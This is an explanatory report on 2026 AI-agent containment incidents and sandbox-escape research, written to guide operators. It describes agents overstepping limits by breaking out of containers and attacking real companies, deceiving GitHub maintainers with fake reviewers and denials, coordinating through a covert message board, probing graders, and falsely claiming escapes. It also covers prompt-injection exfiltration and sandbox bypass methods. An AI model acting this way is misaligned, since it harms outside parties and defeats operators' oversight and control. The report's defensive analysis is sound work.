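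An operator couldn't have found these flaws by checking for known vulnerabilities, because nobody, including JFrog, knew of them. But the operator could have seen that every agent could reach Artifactory, a complex piece of software with its own route to the internet. A separate firewall that let Artifactory connect only to the registries it needed would probably have made the flaws much less useful, though not harmless, because some sites that supply packages also host code and files that anyone can upload.

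JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. Fast patching helps, and JFrog released fixes to all its customers. But it can't be enough on its own, because the agents got out again soon after the July repair through a different flaw that had no patch. JFrog's other advice, to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach, fits the events better.

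The message board had less to do with flaws. If one agent can write to a place and another can read it, the two can communicate, whatever the place is for. OpenAI deliberately supplied a credential so that agents could install packages, although JFrog describes the channel as "an upload credential left behind", which suggests an oversight by its customer. The July board didn't need the credential. METR found that creating the folders took only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see each other's downloads before any of them tried to communicate.

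The board let agents pool their work, so that one agent's discovery became a starting point for hundreds. Agents also posted instructions there. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that its instructions didn't cover this, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as authorisation and continued. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another of the operator's own agents. Some agents read the board and declined to take part.

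Many companies have similar channels without recognizing them. Two coding agents in separate sandboxes may share a package cache, a ticket system or a code repository. An operator estimating how far a problem with one agent could spread therefore can't treat the two as independent, although nothing in the incident suggests that they would normally conspire through a shared system.

### How many agents took part, and why

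METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never used the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

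About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The other 5% or so ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but with its cybersecurity filters turned off. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU hours, an amount of computing that few operators would give their agents.

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a specified flaw. The agent has to exploit that flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the 93% counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks.

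Many of the tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved were probably impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. That is more than the 22% of tasks the models had never solved, perhaps because OpenAI's version of the test accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

The agents didn't know this. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything, and could have submitted them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also check their method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grading worked. OpenAI's first account had described an attempt to steal test solutions, and its August report still emphasises the search for answers. METR's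 explanation seems better, since the agents already had the answers. The attack didn't improve their scores.

It is hard to tell how much of the behavior was caused by the unsolved tasks themselves, because an agent that solves its task stops, while one that can't keeps running and has more time to explore. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they used more reasoning, so part of the 93% may reflect time as well as difficulty. These agents had a large budget and a task they couldn't finish, and they rarely gave up.

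That combination also occurs outside hacking tests. The agent in the 8 May run was filling in a spreadsheet with links it couldn't open, and office workers often give agents broken links. But that run lacked OpenAI's production safeguards, so we can't tell from it how a commercial agent would respond. OpenAI now says it is training its models to recognise broken tasks and then ask for clarification or stop safely.

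### OpenAI's changes to its network and sandboxes

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by denying all outbound traffic from the research containers. It blocked access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from that environment. It also required every workload there to run in a lightweight virtual machine. OpenAI accepted that these controls would slow its research.

The longer-term plan in OpenAI's technical report restricts outbound traffic to a small set of approved destinations, including traffic that goes indirectly through shared services, cloud systems and private network links. High-risk workloads may have no internet access, direct or indirect, apart from a cached service for specific jobs. Firewalls separate from the network gateways enforce the same limits, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from opening a new route.

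OpenAI requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines with two layers of network limits, one around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach. It has expanded its monitoring and plans to keep testing these boundaries with its own models.

The work on supporting services matters most because it deals with the route the agents used. Stronger sandboxes would have helped less, since agents had been getting out through Artifactory since May, well before any of them took over a virtual machine. The second layer of network limits should help if it also applies to the services. OpenAI's list mostly covers routes to the outside and doesn't include separate storage for each run. Removing Artifactory closed the known message board, but agents could create another on any replacement that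 lets them write to a shared space.

Much of this was still in progress when OpenAI published the plan in August. Some research had slowly resumed under the new controls, while other workloads were waiting for upgrades.

### The argument that safeguards were off

OpenAI points out that its customers' agents run with safeguards that this test left out. After the incident, it built an evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the tendency with the commercial product's harness and system prompt was under 1% of that with the lighter, generic prompts OpenAI uses in research. The OpenAI report calls the product Codex in one passage and ChatGPT in another.

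The hundredfold reduction comes from parts of an agent that a vendor or operator can change without retraining the model. OpenAI doesn't give the baseline rate or the number of runs. It writes that the tendency "can drop" this far, so the figure may be the best result rather than a typical one. METR didn't check the figure because safeguards were outside the scope of its investigation.

The number of agents also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in ten tampered with outside systems under the research prompt and one in a thousand did under the commercial prompt. At the lower rate, a company with 30 agents would probably never see a case, but a laboratory running 30,000 would expect about 30. The harm might not fall in proportion to the rate, because one agent started the main message board and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours.

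Commercial products also have filters that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI found that these would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. This is less reassuring for an ordinary operator, because the assigned task was itself hacking and could be flagged from the start. If an agent is assigned a spreadsheet to complete, the filters have nothing to flag until it begins probing the network. OpenAI also reports a favourable result for its automatic review.

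OpenAI is probably right that its commercial agents are much less likely to behave like this, but that doesn't excuse the network design. Operators limit outbound network access in case the model does something unexpected. A better prompt makes unexpected behavior rarer, but it doesn't strengthen the limit.

### Data leaving through an allowed domain

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's commercial desktop agent for general office work, had a similar weakness six months earlier. It runs code in a virtual machine and allows outgoing traffic only to approved domains. Two days after its release in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that it could still leak a user's files (*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*).

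The allowlist had to include Anthropic's own API, since Cowork can't function without it. But the API also accepts file uploads from anyone with an Anthropic account. In the demonstration, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The virtual machine and the allowlist both worked as designed, and the proxy forwarded the traffic because it was going to an approved address.

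Anthropic lists this among the risks it missed, though it had some warning. In 2025, before Cowork existed, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had described the same route out of Claude's code execution environment, and PromptArmor called the weakness known but unresolved. Willison (2026), in the developer blog entry *14th January 2026*, explained that the allowlist exists to stop planted instructions from sending data out, but Anthropic's API is on it.

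Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function it can reach at that domain. The company added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to that machine, which blocks requests with an attacker's key. The check has to happen on the user's side, because on Anthropic's servers a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

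Claude Code had a related flaw. For many versions, until 2.1.163, its web-fetching tool treated all of huggingface.co as pre-approved, according to the Vulners vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*. Anyone can create a repository on Hugging Face, so the agent could contact pages that an attacker controlled without asking the user.

Researchers demonstrated the Cowork leak, and Anthropic's account mentions no customer who lost data through it. The leak also began with planted instructions, whereas OpenAI's agents acted on their own. But it happened in a publicly sold product with its normal safeguards, and it was easier than the OpenAI incident in that it required neither a persistent research model nor an unknown flaw in the network software.

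Before approving a domain, an operator needs to know who else can hold an account there, whether the agent can upload anything, and whether the service will fetch other addresses on the agent's behalf. Many of the domains that coding agents need most, such as code-hosting sites, accept uploads and let almost anyone open an account. Operators will usually have to allow some of them anyway, so it becomes more important to limit the files and credentials that the agent can read.

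## The Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute incidents: agents with open internet access

OpenAI's agents had to find flaws in a package server before they could reach the internet. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported tests in which agents already had internet access. Anthropic had believed that its test environments were cut off from the internet, while AISI had allowed access on purpose. In both cases, agents used that access against people and companies outside the tests.

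Both organisations were measuring hacking ability, and both ran the models with their hacking filters switched off.

### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

Irregular is a security-testing company that builds simulated networks for AI developers. Its tests for Anthropic were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Claude did have internet access.

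Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July after a review of 141,006 test runs, describes three incidents with three different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target in four runs and found a real company with the same name online. It took credentials from that company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data.
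- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the agent used to enter that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model couldn't reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

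The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found somewhat encouraging, now looks partly like luck. When Anthropic (2026) reran the model from points in the same transcript for a September reassessment, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. The reassessment also added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. A search of about 481 million further transcripts found nothing else as serious.

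That makes seven known runs, a tiny share of the total. But the total includes many runs in which the agent may never have found the open connection, so the small share is weak evidence of what agents do once they find one.

### Who was supposed to check the connection

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also says that internet access was "unintentionally made available". Neither company has explained what it had assumed or who was responsible for ensuring the environment was sealed. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions and agreeing them with customers, which suggests that the earlier record was incomplete. It also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so its engineers may not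 have seen a connected environment as a fault.

The two companies' shared understanding of the exercise also had gaps. Anthropic thinks it plausible that publishing a package on PyPI was the intended solution to Mythos 5's task, but still isn't sure. An operator who doesn't know the intended solution can't easily tell whether an agent has gone off course or is doing well.

Other Irregular customers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test, again because the site shared a name with the fictional target. Willison (2026) collected later disclosures from Meta and Google, whose models also broke into real companies during Irregular's tests. Four developers therefore relied on the same partner's test environments. The first known incident was in January, but none of the four has reported noticing a problem before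 July.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward points out that Irregular blames the name clash on human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the chance that somebody registers a matching domain after the test is built. These are different causes, and Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run directly addresses only the last. Woodward is right about this, but the name mattered less than the internet access, because an agent in a sealed environment wouldn't have found the real company even if it had gone looking for it.

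Anthropic accepts that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the agent's own container had direct internet access, so a single attempted connection from inside it would have revealed the mistake. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found about 30 actions into the exercise, so a test from its starting point might have found nothing. Operators therefore have to test from every machine and account the agent can reach. A coding agent that can log in to a build server, for example, also gains that server's network access, whatever rules apply to its own sandbox.

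### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. After the incidents, it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic says it also follows internally.

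By default, these tests now run with no internet access. The environment may connect only to the model's own API, the keys for that API stay outside it, and the partner has to verify the configuration before every evaluation. If a test does need the internet, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its declared scope. The partner also has to confirm that the task can be solved, and each prompt has to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. (The practices also cover escape testing and live monitoring.)

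The list is a large improvement on an unwritten assumption. Anthropic addresses it to its partners, so they are presumably responsible for verifying the network. But Anthropic's prompt contained a false statement about the network, and Anthropic could have tested that statement itself. A company that runs agents on a contractor's infrastructure would do well to ask for the result of the connectivity check, or repeat the check, rather than accept an assurance that it was done.

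### The UK institute's open connection

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises), one of them new. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's.

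In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they weren't 19 separate incidents.

That agent searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found an unrelated open-source project. It proposed a change to the project's code that looked like a bug fix but contained malware. To get the change approved, it created a second account that posed as an independent reviewer, and it emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. It also planted instructions for any coding agents reading the project's pages. When another GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that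 it then swapped in a new version of the malware while claiming to have fixed a mistake.

A human maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on someone being vigilant.

The agents also affected each other's runs. One left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI's agents communicated through a public website, whereas OpenAI's agents had used an internal package server that OpenAI could shut down.

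### Containment failure and authority failure

AISI's case was an authority failure, like the PocketOS deletion, because the agents misused a connection that the institute had given them. The agents ran in virtual machines that isolated them from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) classifies the case the same way and warns against confusing it with a sandbox escape.

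The Anthropic incidents are harder to label, because Anthropic had intended a barrier that didn't exist. From the agents' side they were authority failures too. The agents got past weak passwords and other defences, but these belonged to the victims, not the operator. Press reports have blurred the difference. The headline of CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* uses the term "sandbox escape", although Irregular had stressed that there was none, as Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported.

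The label affects what an operator fixes. Even if AISI had used much stronger virtual machines, the malicious code change would still have reached GitHub, because it travelled over a connection AISI had provided. Limits on outbound traffic would have helped more. But if the agents had to download tools, an allowlist would probably have included GitHub, where the most serious activity took place. AISI says it is building finer network controls into its ranges.

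Withholding credentials wouldn't have been enough either. The PocketOS agent misused a token it found in a file, whereas the Mythos 5 agent registered its own GitHub accounts. An agent with an open connection can gain new access by signing up for accounts, so an operator who lists only the credentials the agent starts with will underestimate what it can do.

Willison (2026) was most surprised that AISI ran these agents with no network sandboxing. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It will now require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI originally allowed access because agents need to download tools, and most companies could give the same reason for their coding agents. This is a good reason to allow downloads, but an open connection also lets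 an agent send email, create accounts and post to other people's projects.

### What the agents believed

AISI says it can't be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because it believed they were simulated, "arguably reasonably". In September, it withdrew this claim as too strong because it rested on what the model had said it believed.

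Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the PyPI incident, one at a time. The fresh instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. Partly from this comparison, Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

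AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They started from a summary of the agent's earlier work, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools. With 16 such additions, it continued the attack in all 25 samples, even though it usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person.

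Five of the six other models compared showed the same gap between their answers and their actions. For three of those five, the gap largely disappeared when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether a real person would be harmed. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on a model's answers about what is off limits to predict what it will do halfway through a long task.

These findings come from hacking exercises, and the measured rates vary widely with the setup. In 100 simulated scenarios modelled on the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, including Claude Opus 5 (1%) and Mythos 5.1 (0.3%). In Anthropic's own simulation of its PyPI incident, the same two models behaved harmfully roughly 30% of the time.

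The low figures in AISI's study are also hard to interpret. The newer Claude models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which may have made them behave better. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but it gave practical obstacles as its main reason, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. The figure for GPT-6 Astra may be too high, because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

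Commercial agents have protections that these tests lacked. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three July incidents, and that automatic review in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. AISI notes that the configurations it tested aren't commercially available, although Anthropic gives some partners Mythos 5 without those filters. The testers had also told the agents to attack something, which most companies never do. The incidents are therefore better evidence about network assumptions and unclear limits than about how often a commercial agent would attack an outside party. A company can get those assumptions and limits wrong with any agent.

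### Stating the limits of the task

None of Anthropic's four prompts stated which systems were in scope. Irregular says that the instructions in its name-clash test gave the target's internal addresses, but those addresses didn't rule out other targets. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt did identify the networks that agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that they weren't. But it didn't explain how agents were allowed to use the open internet, and it didn't rule out deceiving people. AISI writes that it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

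Anthropic now asks partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the environment is connected to the internet by mistake, but an agent that trusts the claim has reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated.

Clear limits influence agents, but the effect can fade quickly. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with an added message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it read before acting, but only 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier. These reruns began with an agent already committed to a harmful plan, so a limit stated at the start of an ordinary task may hold better. When AISI's researchers included a section headed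 "DO NOT ATTACK" in the agent's summary, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that an operator would normally put such a rule in the prompt.

Summaries can also introduce mistakes. In the AISI incident, the agent's summary misleadingly described real people as "personas", and this wording carried over into its later work. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's summaries can lose an instruction. An operator can repeat every instruction, but that won't correct a false statement in the agent's summary.

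### Whether the task can be done within its limits

Opus 4.7 and the research model turned to the internet after failing to reach the targets they had been given. In some of AISI's runs, the agent wrongly concluded from a faulty prompt that it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope. OpenAI's agents had likewise spent much of their effort on tasks that were probably impossible. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains the behavior, because some agents did the same even when they had the instructions they needed.

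AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, and Anthropic asks its partners for something similar. These checks suit evaluators, who may run one task hundreds of times. A company can also check recurring jobs, for example by confirming that a coding agent assigned to repair a test can reach the database the test uses. It can't check every request its developers type during the day, and some of those requests will be impossible with the agent's access.

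In those cases the agent needs an acceptable way to give up. In the January incident, for example, the early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had tried to abort its task and couldn't, although Anthropic has investigated this incident less thoroughly than the others.

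## Sandbox escape tests: what they measure and what they miss

None of AISI's agents tried to leave their virtual machines, but two of OpenAI's agents broke out of their containers in July 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a public test of this ability. It measures how well a model can get out of a container that has a known weakness, but it doesn't test whether an operator's own container has one.

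### What each kind of sandbox separates and shares

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs have to go through it to open a file, start another program or use the network. Sandboxes differ mainly in whether the agent's code uses the host machine's kernel or a separate one.

Operating-system restrictions are the lightest kind of sandbox. The agent's programs run directly on the host, and the kernel blocks some of their requests, such as writing outside the project folder. Seatbelt on macOS, AppContainer on Windows and Bubblewrap on Linux work this way. A container goes further and gives the programs their own view of files, processes and network, but they still use the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on top of software called a hypervisor. gVisor falls between a container and a virtual machine, because it handles a container's requests in a separate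 program that stands in for the kernel.

| Type | What it isolates | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Whatever files, connections and functions the rules block | The kernel, and everything the rules allow |
| Container | Files, processes and network view | The kernel, plus any folders, privileges or control interfaces the operator passes in |
| gVisor | The same, with much less direct contact with the host's kernel | The host's kernel at one remove, plus whatever the operator passes in |
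| Virtual machine | A whole operating system, including its kernel | The hardware and hypervisor, plus any shared folders, network routes and credentials |

The shared kernel matters because coding agents constantly write and run new code, which can attack the kernel directly. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team (staff who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses), therefore recommends full virtualisation and notes that the overhead is often modest compared with that of the model calls. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose guidance Marchand and colleagues cite, treats a hypervisor as the bare minimum and doesn't generally consider an ordinary container a strong boundary on its own. Large cloud providers typically follow this approach or use gVisor, but much of the open-source agent software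 and the tooling on developers' own machines relies on standard Docker containers.

Whichever type of sandbox an operator picks, the operating system or hypervisor has to enforce it. A harness can inspect a command before running it, but it can't see or control the programs that the command starts. NVIDIA points out that attackers often exploit this by reaching a forbidden tool through a permitted one.

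Stronger isolation, such as a virtual machine, can still fail. Claude Cowork runs its code in one, but *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers got Cowork to break out and access files on a Mac. Anthropic partially mitigated the problem.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

An agent that succeeds in an escape test gains access to the machine surrounding its sandbox, so the researchers, from the University of Oxford and AISI, put the container inside a virtual machine. They placed a flag in a file on the virtual machine but outside the container. The agent has one tool that runs commands inside the container and another that submits an answer. If it escapes the container, it can read the flag, but it is still cut off from the computer running the test.

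An attempt counts as a success only if the agent submits the exact flag. This is a better criterion than the agent's own report, because some models claimed escapes that hadn't happened. In the failed attempts that the researchers examined, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success about 87% of the time. It submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt.

The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a planted weakness and a working solution that proves it can be done. Four concern orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight concern the runtime, which starts each container and sets its privileges, and six concern the kernel. Ten tasks rely on flaws catalogued between 2016 and 2024, which an up-to-date host should no longer have. The other eight rely on bad settings, such as a container that runs with nearly all of the host's privileges.

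An expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, from under ten minutes to an hour or two, and two others checked the ratings. All six tasks in the two easiest levels exploit bad settings, which software updates wouldn't fix.

The conditions favour the agent. Testers tell it in its prompt that it is in a container, has to get out, is helping a legitimate security company, and may do anything necessary, but they don't tell it what the weakness is. It usually has administrator rights inside the container, and nobody is watching for intrusions. The test therefore measures what a model can do when asked to escape, and doesn't show how often an agent would try to escape during ordinary work.

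### Scores by difficulty and budget

The first round covered nine models. Each had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% and GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, in 16%.

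Success rates fell sharply as difficulty rose. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of their attempts at level 3 and in none at levels 4 or 5. Opus 4.5's overall score implies that it succeeded in nearly all of its 30 attempts at the two easiest levels. A container with one of the bad settings tested at those levels gave almost no protection against the best models of late 2025.

Success also rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added a similar number of percentage points. This trend is an average over very different tasks, and a model may make no progress on a particular weakness until its budget is large enough. Marchand and colleagues warn that repeated failures at one budget don't show that a weakness is out of reach. Many attempts cost only about $1, so an attacker could afford plenty of them.

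In another version of the test, the researchers told the model what the weakness was. Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks roughly doubled, which means that many of its earlier failures came from not finding the weakness. With a large budget, GPT-5 did about as well without the hint as with it.

Newer models soon did better. The researchers tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved every task at least once in five tries. The comparison is a little unfair to Opus 4.5, which was allowed only a fortieth as many tokens. The paper also lists Opus 4.5's score as 56% in this comparison instead of 49%. This matches 10 of 18 tasks, so it is probably the share of tasks the model solved at least once.

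The new models sometimes crashed their sandboxes while trying to break out, usually early in the attempt. Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its roughly 90 attempts, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's work. This seems right for a server that someone monitors, but a developer whose container crashes may simply restart it.

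### What a score tells an operator

A model that solves an escape task can probably get out of any other container with the same weakness. An operator planning to use the model should assume it can exploit a bad setting if it tries.

A failed escape attempt is harder to interpret than a successful one. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its attempts, far less often than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 stopped before using its full budget in 92% of its failures, and about 46% of its attempts contained language resembling a refusal, so at least part of the drop may reflect reluctance. Reluctance offers less protection than inability, because a differently worded request might overcome it.

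Neither result shows that an operator's sandbox is secure. The tests use the benchmark's own 18 containers, and an operator's container may have several of their weaknesses or none. It may also have an undiscovered flaw, which the benchmark deliberately excludes to keep scores comparable. The benchmark doesn't test escapes from virtual machines either.

Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default, which follows from their results. They also recommend using the benchmark to stress-test configurations, but running the published tasks unchanged would test only the containers that come with them. Operators may find the list of weaknesses more useful, since they can compare it with their own settings.

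Other researchers have tested particular environments. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes SandboxEval, which probes an open-source evaluation framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while untrusted code is running. Its results are closer to what an operator needs to know about its own setup. Rashidi also found that researchers almost never compare isolation with finer-grained permissions on a shared benchmark, so an operator who must choose between spending on virtual machines and on tighter permissions has little evidence to go on.

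Escape tests also leave out authority failures. One study in Rashidi's survey measured how often agents take harmless actions that nobody requested, and found rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. Rashidi found no paper on access control that addressed the problem.

While developing the benchmark, the researchers discovered that models had escaped in four ways nobody had planned. Two used default login credentials that were still active in the virtual machine. The researchers removed these routes, then read through successful attempts to look for others. If people building an escape test could leave default credentials in place, a busy company can easily do the same. Rashidi similarly criticizes research on enforcing rules for agents for not dealing with mistakes in the rules themselves.

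### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

An agent can also affect the host without breaking the sandbox itself. The security company Pillar published seven ways past the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or rely on.

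An agent whose own commands are confined to a sandbox can still get a command run on the host if it is allowed to write certain project files. A code editor constantly reads the project folder to find the right version of Python, scan the Git history and load saved tasks. It often does this through helper programs that run outside the sandbox with the developer's own permissions, and some project files tell these helpers which commands to run.

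| What failed | Tool | Vendor's response, according to Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| A Python helper outside the sandbox ran a program the agent had changed | Cursor | Fixed |
| The sandbox's file rules missed Git settings kept under another folder name | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Hooks (commands that run automatically at certain events) in the project ran outside the sandbox | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
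| The editor ran a task file the agent had written | Antigravity | Google downgraded the report |
| The sandbox allowed everything not on a list of blocked functions, and the list was incomplete | Antigravity | Google downgraded the report |
| A list of safe commands trusted the command's name without considering its options | Codex | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |
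| The agent could reach Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed |

Pillar lists no fix for either Antigravity finding. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors have patched and that Google downgraded the two Antigravity findings. Only three companies make the four tools, so the count of three vendors would have to include Google. For the Docker problem, Pillar cites a single advisory without saying which of the three affected tools it covers, so anyone using Gemini CLI would have to ask Google whether it is covered.

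Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but considered the flaws difficult to exploit, because an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing planted instructions. That obstacle is real but not very high, since developers open other people's repositories all the time. Pillar's summary mentions no attack on a customer. The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 built its coding-agent category around this situation, requiring entries to start from something the attacker controlled, such as a repository or web page, and to work during common use. According to Rashidi, contestants broke into Codex once and Cursor twice, while several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendors already knew about.

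A repository may also cause harm before the user decides whether to trust it. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code, both since patched, that took effect while it was opening a project, before the user had confirmed that the project was trustworthy. One could run the project's code, and the other could leak data, including Anthropic API keys.

SandboxEscapeBench would have missed most of what Pillar found. One of its tasks is similar in that a scheduled job on the host copies files out of the container, but it depends on a 2019 flaw in the copying tool. No task includes a developer's editor. A virtual machine wouldn't necessarily prevent these escapes. If the agent's commands run inside it but the editor runs on the host and reads the same project folder, a file written in the virtual machine can still trigger a command on the host. Running the editor in the virtual machine too would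 confine the command.

Cohen and colleagues suggest asking vendors which files the agent can write, which programs on the host trust those files, and which background services the agent can reach. They also suggest asking what gets logged when a trusted program runs something the agent wrote. Pillar sells a product that records these events, but the questions are useful whether or not an operator buys it.

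### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory:

1. Block network connections except to known-good destinations.
2. Block the agent from writing files outside its workspace, normally the project folder.
3. Block it from changing configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace.

The first two controls do little against attacks through project files, because the agent writes only where it is allowed to, and the sandbox's network limits don't apply to the program that later acts on the file. Both are still important for other reasons, such as preventing data leaks.

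The third control addresses the problem directly. NVIDIA specifically mentions hooks and doesn't let the user approve an exception, so a developer who wants to change such a file has to edit it by hand. Applied strictly, this would have stopped the attack through Cursor's hooks and probably the one through Antigravity's task file. It will annoy developers who want an agent to set up a project for them, but if they were asked to approve a settings file, they could easily do so without checking it.

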